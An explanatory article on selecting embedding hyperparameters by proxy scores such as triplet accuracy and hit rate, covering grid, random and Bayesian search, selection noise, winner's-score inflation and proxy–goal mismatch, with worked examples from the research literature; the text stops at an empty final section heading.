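# Choosing embedding settings by a proxy score, and how the choice can overfit the proxy

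## Embeddings, their settings and the scores used to compare them

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents an item such as a word, a document or a song. A program computes the vectors from data so that similar items are close together. Search engines, recommendation services and text classifiers then use the vectors in place of the items. Le and Mikolov (2014) point out in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* that a method that only counts words treats "powerful", "strong" and "Paris" as equally far apart. An embedding can place "powerful" near "strong" and far from "Paris".

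Before training an embedding, people have to choose its hyperparameters, or settings, such as how many numbers each vector holds. One complete combination of settings is a configuration. Different configurations trained on the same text give different vectors, so people usually train many, score each on a test that takes little compute, and keep the one with the best score.

### Comparing two vectors

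The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors x and y it is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (length of x × length of y)

where x · y, the dot product, means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. Take three invented vectors of two numbers each: car = (3, 4), train = (4, 3) and piano = (4, −3). Each has length 5, because √(9 + 16) = 5. The dot product of car and train is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For car and piano it is 12 − 12 = 0, and the cosine is 0. Doubling car to (6, 8) changes neither result, since the cosine depends only on direction. It runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Real vectors are longer: the full-size ones from Google's current open model have 768 numbers, according to Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*.

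### How word2vec and doc2vec work

Much of the research on embedding settings concerns word2vec, a program that learns word vectors from plain text. It rests on the idea that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, comes from Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. The program moves through the text and pairs each word with the words a few positions to either side. Every word has one vector for its role as the centre word and another for its role as a neighbour; users normally keep only the centre-word vectors. For a centre word w, a true neighbour c and k words n₁ … nₖ drawn at random (the negative samples), the training loss is

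loss = −log σ(w · c) − Σ log σ(−w · nᵢ)

with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when w · c grows and when the dot products with the random words shrink. Training adjusts the vectors in small steps to lower it. Since "car" and "train" share many neighbours, the same pushes act on both, and the two vectors drift together.

Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, give the exact target of this process. The loss over a whole text is lowest when

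w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

where PMI, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often w and c occur together than they would by chance.

Doc2vec, which Le and Mikolov introduced under the name Paragraph Vector, gives each document a vector. One version combines the document's vector with the vectors of several consecutive words to predict the next word. A simpler version uses the document's vector alone to predict words sampled from the document. For a document that arrives after training, doc2vec trains only the new vector and keeps all other parameters fixed.

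Word2vec can also be trained on sequences of items other than words. In *Word2vec applied to Recommendation*, Caselles-Dupré, Lesaint and Royo-Letelier (2018) trained it on listening sessions and purchase histories, with songs or products in place of words.

### Settings of word2vec and doc2vec

*Vector length.* Longer vectors can hold more distinctions, but they take more memory and training time, and training has to fit more numbers to the same amount of text. No length is right in general. *Document Embedding with Paragraph Vectors* (Dai, Olah and Le, 2015) tried a range of lengths for doc2vec, and the best was 10,000 numbers on Wikipedia articles but only 100 on scientific papers from arXiv.

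The *context window* is the greatest distance at which a word still counts as a neighbour. The default in Gensim, a common library, is five positions. For each centre word, word2vec draws the width at random between one and the maximum, so nearer words count more. With a maximum of five, a word five positions away is included only a fifth of the time. A wide window tends to give similar vectors to words from the same topic, while a narrow one tends to do so for words that could replace each other in a sentence. Le and Mikolov found that varying the window between 5 and 12 changed the error rate of a film-review classifier by 0.7 percentage points, when the best error rate was 7.42 percent.

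*Passes over the data.* Gensim again defaults to five passes. With too few, the vectors stay close to their random starting values. Extra passes take time and can make the vectors fit accidents of the training text. Chamberlain, Rossi and colleagues (2020) saw this overfitting in *Tuning Word2vec for Large Scale Recommendation Systems* when they switched off the random window widths. Performance on held-out data dropped after an optimal number of passes.

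Levy and colleagues distinguish two effects of the number of negative samples, k. A larger k gives a better estimate of the distribution of random words, and it also shifts the training target through the term log k. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 samples for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones. In their test, increasing k from 5 to 15 raised accuracy on word analogies from 59 to 61 percent and training time from 38 to 97 minutes.

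*Exponent of the negative-sampling distribution.* The program draws negative samples with a probability proportional to f^α, where f is a word's frequency in the text. If one word is 16 times as common as another, the program draws it 16 times as often with α = 1, eight times as often with the default α = 0.75, and equally often with α = 0. With α = −0.5 it draws the common word only a quarter as often, so rare words make up most of the negative samples. Mikolov and colleagues found 0.75 better than 1 or 0 on every language task they tried, and many later users never changed it.

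*Subsampling of frequent words.* Words like "the" carry little information because they occur next to almost everything. Word2vec discards each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is a threshold and f is the word's share of the text (the released code uses a slightly different formula). At t = 0.00001, a word that makes up a thousandth of the text loses 90 percent of its occurrences. Word2vec discards these words before it forms its pairs, so the remaining words move closer together and the window in effect widens. In tests by Mikolov and colleagues with five negative samples, subsampling cut training time from 38 minutes to 14. Accuracy rose from 54 to 58 percent on analogies of meaning but fell from 63 to 61 percent on analogies of grammar, so even within a single test, whether subsampling improves accuracy depends on which questions are counted.

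### Settings of pretrained text-embedding models

Many developers now download a finished embedding model or pay to use one instead of training their own, but they still make choices that change the vectors.

One setting is the choice of model. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) presents a current family of models in two sizes, with about 8 billion and 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). EmbeddingGemma 2 has 744 million parameters and handles images, sound and video as well as text. Larger models take more computation to run, and changing the model later usually means recomputing every stored vector.

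Many models also expect a short instruction before the text, such as one that labels it as a search query. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, ran six models on eleven datasets with about 40 sensible wordings of the instruction for each dataset. The spread of scores across wordings (standard deviation divided by mean) was typically 2 to 6 percent, but reached 30 to 45 percent for some combinations of model and task. They estimate that trying a handful of wordings can raise the score by up to 10 percentage points. Such gains probably don't come from the model following the instruction better. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, tested 47 instructions on a set of science questions. Relevant instructions generally did better, but a string of random keystrokes was among the top scorers for one of the strongest models.

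Users can also choose how many numbers each vector contains. Some developers use Matryoshka representation learning to train models so that the first part of each vector works on its own. The user keeps the first m numbers and, as *X-Embedding* (2026) explains, rescales them so that the shortened vector has length 1. Using fewer numbers saves storage and search time but can lower scores, by an amount that varies by task. Schechter Vera and colleagues report a mean score on programming-code tasks of 78.7 with all 768 numbers, 77.2 with 512, 76.2 with 256 and 71.4 with 128. Nearly all of the drop from 768 to 512 comes from a few tasks. The score for matching questions to database queries fell from 72.5 to 61.1, while the score for finding programs that solve a given problem stayed at 89.2.

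Finally, models accept only a limited amount of text, so users split long documents into chunks and embed each chunk separately. Large chunks mix in irrelevant text, while small ones may cut a claim in two. Some users reduce the second problem with overlap, repeating a few words at each boundary. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Kuhn, 2026) compared 36 ways of splitting with five models. Grouping whole paragraphs scored about 0.459 on nDCG@5, a measure that gives more credit the higher a relevant result ranks in the top five. Cutting after a fixed number of characters scored below 0.244. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) found that methods requiring heavy computation rarely beat simple ones consistently, and that the best choice varied with the model, the dataset, the size of the collection and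 the score. These findings are compatible, since grouping paragraphs takes little computation.

### Goals, proxy scores and how to compute them

The goal is good performance at the task the developer wants the embedding for, such as making recommendations that people take up. A proxy score is an easier measurement that the developer uses in place of the goal to compare configurations. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) divides the available tests into intrinsic and extrinsic, or downstream, evaluation. Intrinsic evaluation scores the vectors directly. Extrinsic evaluation takes more computation, because it feeds the vectors into a system that performs another task, such as judging whether a review is favourable, and scores that system. A downstream score can also be a proxy, if its task differs from the one the developer cares about.

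The oldest intrinsic test uses human ratings. People rate how similar the words in each of n pairs are, the program computes the cosine for the same pairs, and Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orderings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a pair's rank in the human list and its rank in the model's list (the formula assumes no ties). If four pairs have human ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and model ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The score depends heavily on what the raters took "similar" to mean. Wang and colleagues note that car and train are similar, whereas car and road are merely related, and that similarity and relatedness are easily confused in these tests.

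Analogy accuracy uses questions of the form "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?" The program computes Berlin − Germany + France from the three vectors and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, leaving out the three words in the question. Only an exact match counts:

analogy accuracy = questions answered exactly / all questions

Triplet accuracy suits documents. Each test case consists of an item a, a related item b and an unrelated item c, and

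triplet accuracy = cases with cos(a, b) > cos(a, c) / all cases

Dai and colleagues wrote 172 Wikipedia triplets by hand. Some are easy ("Deep learning" belongs closer to "Machine learning" than to "Computer network") and some are hard ("San Diego" belongs closer to "Los Angeles" than to "San Jose"). The team also generated 19,876 triplets from Wikipedia's categories and 20,000 from the subject labels of arXiv papers. Random vectors would score about 50 percent on these triplets.

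For recommendation, the common score is the hit rate. The tester takes a user's history, hides the last item, and looks up the ten nearest neighbours of the item before it:

HR@10 = cases with the hidden item among the ten / all cases

Low scores can still be far above chance. On a collection of about 510,000 music tracks, where random picks would succeed once in 51,000 tries, Chamberlain and colleagues got 3.5 percent with word2vec's default settings. The score is also strict because a song the listener would have enjoyed counts as a miss if they played something else.

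### Why developers need a proxy at all

The lowest training loss is an unreliable guide to the best configuration because many settings change the loss formula or the examples it is applied to. In word2vec, the loss for each pair has k + 1 terms, where k is the number of negative samples. If every vector is zero, each term equals −log 0.5, or 0.693, so the loss is 4.16 with five negative samples and 11.09 with fifteen, even though the vectors are identical and equally useless. The exponent α changes how hard the negative samples are to tell from true neighbours, and the window and subsampling change which pairs the program has to predict. Newer models have the same problem. The contrastive loss in EmbeddingGemma 2 compares each correct match with the other items in the same training batch, so its value depends on the batch size, as well as on a scaling constant called the temperature. Vector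 length and the number of passes don't change word2vec's formula, so for those settings one could compare losses on held-out text. But that comparison would measure how well the vectors predict neighbouring words, which is rarely what people want them for.

Measuring the goal itself is usually impractical. Chamberlain and colleagues worked on Twitter's recommendations of accounts to follow, where the goal was for people to follow the recommended accounts. They could observe this only in a trial with real users, and a single training run on data of that size may take days. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues openly used the prediction of a user's next item as an offline proxy for recommendation. They evaluated 300,000 models in their search, more than any service could try on its customers.

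### Selection noise and proxy–goal mismatch

The configuration with the best proxy score can still be the wrong choice, for either of two reasons. The first is selection noise. The test set is finite, so the top scorer among many configurations probably owes part of its lead to the particular cases in it. A larger test set reduces this error. The second is proxy–goal mismatch, a difference between what the proxy rewards and what the goal needs. Adding test cases does not remove it, just as adding questions to a written test of traffic rules tells an employer little about how well drivers steer. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise it, applies when configurations are selected hard on such a proxy.

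The best accuracy Dai and colleagues report on their 172 handwritten triplets is 93 percent, with a standard error of about two percentage points, so two configurations one point apart may well be equally good. With 20,000 triplets and an accuracy of 85 percent, the standard error falls to a quarter of a point. But in the triplets generated from Wikipedia's categories, "Barack Obama" is closer to "Britney Spears" than to "China", because the two people share a category. A site meant to lead readers from the Obama article to background on foreign policy would need the opposite ranking, and adding more triplets of the same kind would not make the score a better measure of what that site needs.

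## How a grid search against a proxy score works

Both errors enter when a developer picks one configuration out of many. The simplest way to pick is a grid search, in which the developer chooses a few values for each setting, trains an embedding with every combination, and keeps the combination with the best proxy score. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the "factorial design" that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in the 1930s for planning experiments.

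### The procedure step by step

1. Choose the settings to vary and list a few values for each, say windows of 5, 10 and 20 words, vector lengths of 100 and 300, and 5 or 20 passes over the text.
2. Form every combination. Here there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 configurations.
3. Train each configuration several times with different random seeds. A seed is the number from which the program generates its random choices.
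4. Score every trained embedding on a selection set, meaning test cases that played no part in training, and average the scores of each configuration over its seeds.
5. Keep the configuration with the highest average.
6. Score the winner again on a test set that neither training nor selection has used, and report this second score. The first one is the highest of twelve and therefore tends to be too high.

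The seeds in step 3 matter because word2vec starts from random vectors and draws its negative samples at random, so two runs with the same settings give different embeddings. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) shows that three word2vec models that differ only in their random start give different lists of the ten nearest neighbours of "international". *Word Embeddings* (2020) covers 128 runs of fastText, a relative of word2vec, with default settings on the same Wikipedia text in shuffled order. Two such runs could get entirely different scores on word analogies.

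Suppose that configuration A scores 80.5, 81.0 and 84.5 percent with three seeds, and configuration B scores 82.5, 83.0 and 83.5. A developer who ran each configuration only once might pick A if its one run happened to score 84.5. B has the higher average, 83.0 against 82.0. But all the runs use the same test cases, so if those cases happen to suit B, averaging over seeds doesn't correct for it, and the developer needs more test cases.

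### How the number of runs grows

With m settings, n₁ values for the first, n₂ for the second and so on, and r seeds,

runs = r × n₁ × n₂ × … × nₘ

The small example above takes 36 runs. Each further setting multiplies the total:

| Setting added to the grid | Values | Configurations | Runs with 3 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context window | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Vector length | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Passes over the text | 2 | 12 | 36 |
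| Negative-sampling exponent | 5 | 60 | 180 |
| Subsampling threshold | 4 | 240 | 720 |

A run with 20 passes also takes four times as long as one with 5. Together the 36 runs make 18 × 5 + 18 × 20 = 450 passes. At ten minutes a pass, one machine needs 75 hours for these 36 runs and about two months for all 720.

No run depends on another, so a developer with enough machines can do them all at once. In *Doc2Vec on the PubMed corpus*, Dynomant, Darmoni and colleagues (2019) trained 1,920 doc2vec models this way on a computer cluster, one for each combination of six settings. They kept the runs short by using only 85,000 article abstracts, then trained the final model on 15.9 million with the winning settings. Searching on a small collection saves a lot of time, but it assumes that the best settings for that collection are also the best for a large one.

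### Random search and Bayesian optimisation

In a random search, the developer gives a range for each setting, and the program draws configurations from these ranges until the budget runs out. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explain the advantage using an example with two settings, only one of which affects the score much. A grid of nine runs tests three values of the important setting, three times each, while nine random draws test nine different values. They found that only a few settings mattered for most datasets, but which ones varied between datasets, so a developer can't leave the unimportant ones out of the grid beforehand.

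In experiments with neural networks, random search found models at least as good as those from a grid search in a small fraction of the computing time. It did less well against experts who had combined a grid with tuning by hand. On a problem with 32 settings, random search matched the experts on four of seven datasets, beat them on one and lost on two.

If a share p of all configurations is good enough, the chance that K random draws include at least one of them is

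1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Franceschi and colleagues consider a case where three settings matter and any value in the better half of each one's range is good enough. A random draw then succeeds with probability p = 1/8, so 23 draws give a 95 percent chance of at least one success, however many unimportant settings there are. A grid with two values for each of ten settings needs 1,024 configurations. However, random draws can leave gaps. If two settings each have their range divided in half, a 2 × 2 grid puts one configuration in each of the four quarters, while four random draws miss at least one quarter about 91 percent of the time.

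Fast Forward Labs' *How (and when) to enable early stopping for Gensim's Word2Vec* (2021) gives a worked example with product recommendations. The search drew 15 configurations, with vector lengths from 10 to 100, windows from 3 to 25 and exponents from −1 to 1. It didn't vary the number of passes, because that would have multiplied the configurations. Instead, each run could take up to 50 passes, and the program computed the hit rate after each pass and stopped runs that were falling behind the others. Only six of the 15 ran to the end. A second search also stopped runs whose hit rate had levelled off. No run then used all 50 passes, and the best embedding was about as good as before.

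Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide what to try next. The program first trains a few configurations and fits a statistical model to their scores. The model predicts the score of every untried configuration and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then trains a configuration whose predicted score is either high or very uncertain, adds the result to its data, and repeats. Shahmirzadi, Lugowski and Younge (2018), in *Text Similarity in Vector Space Models*, allowed ten rounds per setting when they tuned doc2vec on patents, or 60 rounds for six settings. A grid with three values for each of the four numerical settings and two for each of the two binary settings would have needed 324 runs. Each round of Bayesian optimisation has to wait for the one before, so extra machines help less than in a grid search.

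Most developers still tune by hand. Manual tuning was the most common method in the survey in *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022), followed by Bayesian optimisation, grid search and random search. More recently, researchers have asked language models to propose configurations. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) found that classical methods did better when the list of settings was fixed, and that several language-model methods did worse than random search. This seems to be partly because small and mid-sized models lose track of earlier trials. Stronger models may not have this weakness. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026), which studied tabular data, recommends starting a classical search from a good default configuration instead of paying for a language model.

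A better search method finds a high proxy score in fewer runs, but it doesn't test whether the proxy is good.

### Building a proxy from existing labels

All these methods need a score that a program can compute automatically hundreds of times. When people train a model to predict known answers, they can count the correct predictions. But word2vec and doc2vec learn from unlabelled text, and Franceschi and colleagues list the lack of a general score for such training as an open problem in the field. Developers work around this by using labels made for another purpose. To build a triplet, they take two items with the same label as the related pair and an item with a different label as the third.

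Le and Mikolov took their labels from a search engine. They collected the snippets, or short page summaries, from the first ten results for each of a million popular queries. Each triplet had two snippets from the same query, labeled as related, and a random snippet from another query. In their printed example, the first two texts are about finding out who is calling from an unknown number, and the third is about paying a clinic's bills online. They trained on 80 percent of the triplets, chose the settings on 10 percent and reported the error on the remaining 10 percent, as step 6 requires. Doc2vec got 3.82 percent of the triplets wrong, compared with 8.10 percent for weighted word counts and 10.25 percent for averaged word vectors. The score measures agreement with the search engine, and most triplets are probably easy because the third snippet is random.

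The choice of comparison pairs can change how much better one embedding appears than another. Shahmirzadi and colleagues took pairs of patents in which an examiner had rejected one application because the other patent already covered much the same invention. They compared these with three kinds of less similar pair: two random patents, two from the same main class, and two from the same subclass. Their score is the chance that the embedding rates a rejected pair as more similar than a comparison pair, so guessing would score 0.5. With only the titles as text, tuned doc2vec scored 0.907 and weighted word counts 0.786 against random pairs. Against pairs from the same subclass, the scores were 0.646 and 0.643. A developer who used random pairs as a proxy would therefore conclude that doc2vec was well worth its hours of computing, even if the tool was meant for a patent lawyer who has to tell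 apart inventions in one narrow field and would gain almost nothing from it.

*Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) points out that triplet accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two cosines. A triplet counts as a success whether the related and unrelated pairs score 0.81 and 0.80 or 0.9 and 0.1. An embedding that produces gaps as small as the first would be nearly useless for a program that merges two customer records whenever their cosine exceeds a fixed threshold.

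### What the winning vector lengths show

Dai, Olah and Le used three sets of triplets to choose the length of doc2vec vectors. The table gives the best length on each set, with weighted word counts for comparison:

| Triplets | Best vector length | Accuracy of doc2vec | Accuracy of word counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 172 written by hand, Wikipedia | 10,000 | 93.0% | 86.0% |
| 19,876 from Wikipedia categories | 10,000 | 78.8% | 78.3% |
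| 20,000 from arXiv subjects | 100 | 85.0% | 80.4% |

The drop from 10,000 numbers to 100 can't be attributed to the proxy alone, because the text also changed, from 4.49 million encyclopedia articles to 886,000 full scientific papers. The two Wikipedia sets make a cleaner comparison because only the triplets differed. The best size was 10,000 on both. The lead over word counts was seven percentage points on the handwritten set, which is only 12 triplets, and half a point on the other.

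Dai and colleagues don't describe a separate test set. If they had none, they measured the accuracies in the table on the same triplets they used to choose the lengths, so those accuracies would be slightly too high. The effect should be small for the two large sets and could be larger for the set of 172 triplets.

Shahmirzadi and colleagues kept the text fixed and varied the proxy. On patent abstracts, the best vector length was 522 with random comparison pairs, 290 with pairs from the same main class and 491 with pairs from the same subclass. The best window was one word in all three cases. On titles, the best windows were 1, 10 and 1 words, in the same order. The lengths follow no clear pattern, and each comes from a single search with one fixed seed, so luck may explain much of the variation. Lau and Baldwin (2016), in *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec with Practical Insights into Document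 Embedding Generation*, found the best doc2vec settings fairly consistent across two tasks, spotting duplicate forum questions and rating sentence similarity. None of these results shows that changing the proxy alone changes the best settings, which would take controlled experiments with many more runs to establish.

### Every label carries its own idea of similarity

There is better evidence that labels differ in the kind of similarity they reflect. The triplet that places "Barack Obama" closer to "Britney Spears" than to "China" reflects how Wikipedia's editors categorize articles by subject. A configuration that puts the two Americans close together gains a point whether or not readers want that, so over thousands of such triplets the search favors configurations that match the editors' categories.

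In *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings*, Vogel, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) built such triplets from the class hierarchies of Wikidata, a public database. Each of their 903 book triplets has two books from the same or neighbouring genres and a third from the other side of the divide between fiction and non-fiction. Another 2,000 triplets do the same for galaxies, quasars and other astronomical objects. An IBM model that ranked first on the astronomical objects was only average on books, but here too both the data and the labels differed between the two tests.

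*Personalizing Incremental Video Search with Hybrid Text and ID Embeddings* (Kanojiya, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, compares two embeddings of the same catalogue of films and shows. The text embedding learned from descriptions, such as title and genre, and from which titles the same people chose. The other learned only from viewers' choices. In the first test, a language model read the descriptions of two titles and judged whether someone who liked one would probably enjoy the other. On triplets built from these judgements, the text embedding scored 89.5 percent and the other 86.0. The second test used real search sessions and measured how high each embedding ranked the title the user went on to choose. The text embedding did slightly worse here, with an average rank of 11.05 against 10.81 for the other. Kanojiya and colleagues explain that each test favours the embedding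 whose training was closest to the kind of similarity the test measures. The language model was given only descriptions, while the sessions recorded only behaviour. The team used both embeddings because a search ranking that combined them did better than one with either alone.

### Advice from the Gensim mailing list

In *doc2vec quality check*, a thread on the Gensim mailing list, jax79sg (2017), a developer with 18 million short texts from online forms, asked how to tell whether the document vectors were any good. Gordon Mohr, one of Gensim's developers, replied that checking a few examples by eye was slow and barely reliable. He advised building an automatic score that represents the real goal, then running a grid search over many settings. For labels, he pointed to the triplets of Le and Mikolov and of Dai and colleagues, and suggested that texts from the same section of the form could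 serve as related pairs. He warned of vectors "only doing well on the proxy, rather than your true end-goals", and recommended testing in the real application wherever possible.

Three months later the list discussed a search with too few test cases. Candido (2017), in *Doc2Vec*, wanted to match fault reports with about 360,000 documents. The grid had six settings and 900 combinations, of which Candido tried 50 at random. The score came from 14 reports with known solutions and gave full credit when the right document ranked first and less when it ranked lower. The best configuration scored 34.3 percent. With 14 cases, a single document that moves from place 2,000 to first place adds seven points, so the top configurations may have differed only because one document happened to rank higher. Mohr replied that slight differences between them might well be noise or overfitting, and asked for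 more test cases and more widely spaced values. He also advised extending a setting's range whenever its highest or lowest value gives the best score. Candido's best configuration had a window of 4 and a vector length of 100, both the smallest values in the grid.

Dynomant and colleagues wanted to know whether doc2vec could produce the list of similar articles that PubMed, the database of medical literature, shows its readers. Librarians index PubMed articles with subject terms, so the team scored each of its 1,920 models by the share of these terms that an abstract had in common with its ten nearest neighbours, averaged over 15,000 abstracts. The best model scored 25.8 percent. After training on the full collection, it matched PubMed's existing method on a similar measure of shared subject terms. Two doctors and two medical librarians then judged the results for ten articles without knowing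 which method had produced them. They rated doc2vec's suggestions as bad 80 times and the existing method's 24 times. When they ranked the twenty suggestions for each article, doc2vec's came 14th on average and the existing method's 7th. The sample was small and the judges agreed only moderately with one another, but the gap is wide, even though the two methods had similar proxy scores. The judges saw results only from the winning configuration, so one of the other 1,919 might have given better suggestions.

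## Selection noise: why the winning score is too high, and how often it misleads

A score measured on a finite set of test cases has two parts:

observed score = true proxy score + error

A configuration's true proxy score is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of test cases of the same kind. Selection noise comes from error in measuring that score, whereas proxy–goal mismatch is a flaw in the true proxy score itself.

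If a developer picks a configuration in advance, the error in its score is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it. But a search keeps the configuration with the highest observed score, and a configuration is more likely to come first if its error is positive. The winner's score is therefore too high on average.

### The expected score of the luckiest configuration

Suppose that K configurations are equally good, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The winner's score is then too high by σ × m(K) on average, where

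m(K) = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from it falls below x. The integral weights each value x by the chance that one of the K draws lands there while the other K − 1 fall below it.

DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed this integral numerically and got 2.25 for K = 50 and 3.04 for K = 500. For K = 100 it is about 2.51. The common shortcut √(2 ln K) gives 3.03 for K = 100. DasGupta and colleagues advise against it because it is too high unless K is enormous.

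The standard error of an accuracy p on n test cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90 percent on 172 triplets, the size of the handwritten set from Dai and colleagues, it is 2.3 percentage points. At 85 percent on 20,000 triplets it is 0.25 points. Multiplying by m(K) gives the expected inflation of the winning score:

| Equally good configurations | m(K) | Inflation, 172 triplets | Inflation, 20,000 triplets |
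| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1.63 | 3.7 points | 0.41 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.1 points | 0.57 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.7 points | 0.63 points |
| 500 | 3.04 | 7.0 points | 0.77 points |

If 100 configurations all have a true accuracy of 90 percent, the best observed score on the small set of triplets would be close to 96 percent. The number of configurations affects this inflation much less than the number of triplets does. Going from 12 configurations to 500 less than doubles the inflation, while using the larger set of triplets cuts it to about a ninth.

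The real standard error is somewhat larger than 0.25 points, because the calculation treats the triplets as independent when some of them share papers. According to *Speeding up Word Mover's Distance and its variants via properties of distances* (2019), the published arXiv set has 19,998 triplets but only 47,080 different papers. An embedding that misplaces a shared paper may get several triplets wrong at once.

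K is also easy to undercount. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that people often try different ways of preparing their data without realising that this is tuning too, so they neither report it nor allow for it. A developer who runs a grid of 12 configurations on four differently cleaned versions of the text has compared 48, which raises m(K) from 1.63 to about 2.2.

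### Why a shared test set makes the effect smaller

The figures in the table are upper limits because they assume that the errors are independent. In practice the program scores every configuration on the same triplets. If the set happens to contain many hard ones, all the scores drop together, and the order of the configurations stays the same. Only the part of the error that differs between configurations can decide which one wins. If the errors of any two configurations have correlation r, the expected inflation becomes

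σ × m(K) × √(1 − r)

We can calculate the correlation from how often two configurations agree, meaning that both get a test case right or both get it wrong. If both have accuracy a and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a share g₀ = a² + (1 − a)² of the cases, which is 82 percent for a = 0.9. If the observed share is g, the correlation is r = (g − g₀)/(1 − g₀).

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues measured this agreement for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two classifiers agreed on 85 percent of the images on average, compared with the 62 percent expected from their accuracies alone. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6. All 66 classifiers were right on 27.8 percent of the images and all were wrong on 4.7 percent, and these images can't raise one classifier's score above another's.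 Twenty designs from an automated search for good neural networks, tested on smaller images, agreed on 97.5 percent of cases at a mean accuracy of 96.8 percent, again a correlation of about 0.6. The models in a random search over 320 networks were also much more alike than chance would produce.

With r = 0.6, the inflation for 100 configurations falls from 5.7 points to 3.6 on the 172 triplets, and from 0.63 to 0.40 on the 20,000. Embeddings that differ only slightly in one setting may agree more than these classifiers did, which would reduce the inflation further. But word2vec results also vary randomly between training runs, and configurations don't share that part of the error. A developer who trains each configuration with only one seed should expect less benefit from the shared test set.

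### An inflated score can belong to the right choice

If all 100 configurations really are equally good, the winner's score is badly inflated and yet the developer has lost nothing, since any other choice would have been just as good. A wrong choice is possible only if the configurations differ. Suppose their true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, and that the errors are independent. The winner's observed score is then m(K) × √(σ² + τ²) above the average configuration. Part of this lead is real and part is luck, in proportion to the two variances:

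real gain = m(K) × τ² / √(σ² + τ²)

inflation = m(K) × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With perfect measurement, the developer would gain m(K) × τ over the average configuration. Suppose 100 configurations have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best one is then 5.0 points better than average. On 172 triplets, the winner appears to be 7.6 points better than average but is really only 3.3 points better, so the developer loses 1.7 points to noise. On 20,000 triplets, the loss is only about 0.04 points.

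Now suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of only half a point, as might happen late in a search, when the developer compares small variations on a good configuration. With 172 triplets, the real gain is then about 0.3 points out of a possible 1.3. The developer loses only one point, but that is nearly 80 percent of the possible gain.

In this simple model, the winner is still better on average than a configuration picked at random, though a single search can do worse. The winner can be worse even on average when the search uses the noisy score to decide which configuration to try next.

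### Cawley and Talbot's experiments

Cawley and Talbot (2010) gave an early and influential account of such losses in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They used artificial data with two classes, for which they could compute any classifier's true error, and generated a thousand datasets of 64 examples each. On each dataset, a program adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its error as estimated by four-fold cross-validation, in which each quarter of the data in turn serves as test cases for a classifier trained on the other three. The average estimate fell throughout the hundred steps, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 and then slowly rose, because the program had begun to fit the settings to chance features of the 64 examples.

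In another experiment, they kept the training data fixed and chose values for two settings 100 times, each time with a different random test set. With 64 cases per set, the chosen values varied widely, and some of the resulting classifiers were far too simple or far too complicated. With 256 cases, the choices were closer to the true optimum. Many that missed it still gave good results, because a fairly wide range of values worked about equally well.

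Cawley and Talbot then compared two classifiers on thirteen standard datasets, most of them real. The simple classifier had two settings, and the flexible one had a separate setting for each input variable. The simple classifier is a special case of the flexible one, so with ideal settings the flexible one could never do worse. But its test error was significantly higher on most of the datasets and significantly lower on only one. On the heart dataset, with 13 input variables and 170 training examples, the flexible classifier had the better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but it got 22.8 percent of new cases wrong, compared with 16.7 percent for the simple one. The one dataset where the flexible classifier did significantly better had 1,300 training examples, the most of any.

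They also measured how misleading it is to report a score on the same data used for tuning. On all thirteen datasets, this made the error look lower than it was, even with only two settings to tune. The reported error was 3.7 percent instead of 4.3 on a thyroid dataset, and 26.3 percent instead of 27.5 on a breast cancer dataset. Competing methods often differ by no more than this. For word embeddings, Levy and colleagues found a gap of about one point between tuning on the test data and tuning on separate data.

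Cawley and Talbot conclude that a score that is right on average can still lead to a bad choice of configuration if it varies a lot from one test set to another, whereas a score that is too low by the same amount for every configuration does no harm, because the order stays the same.

### How often a search ends with a worse configuration

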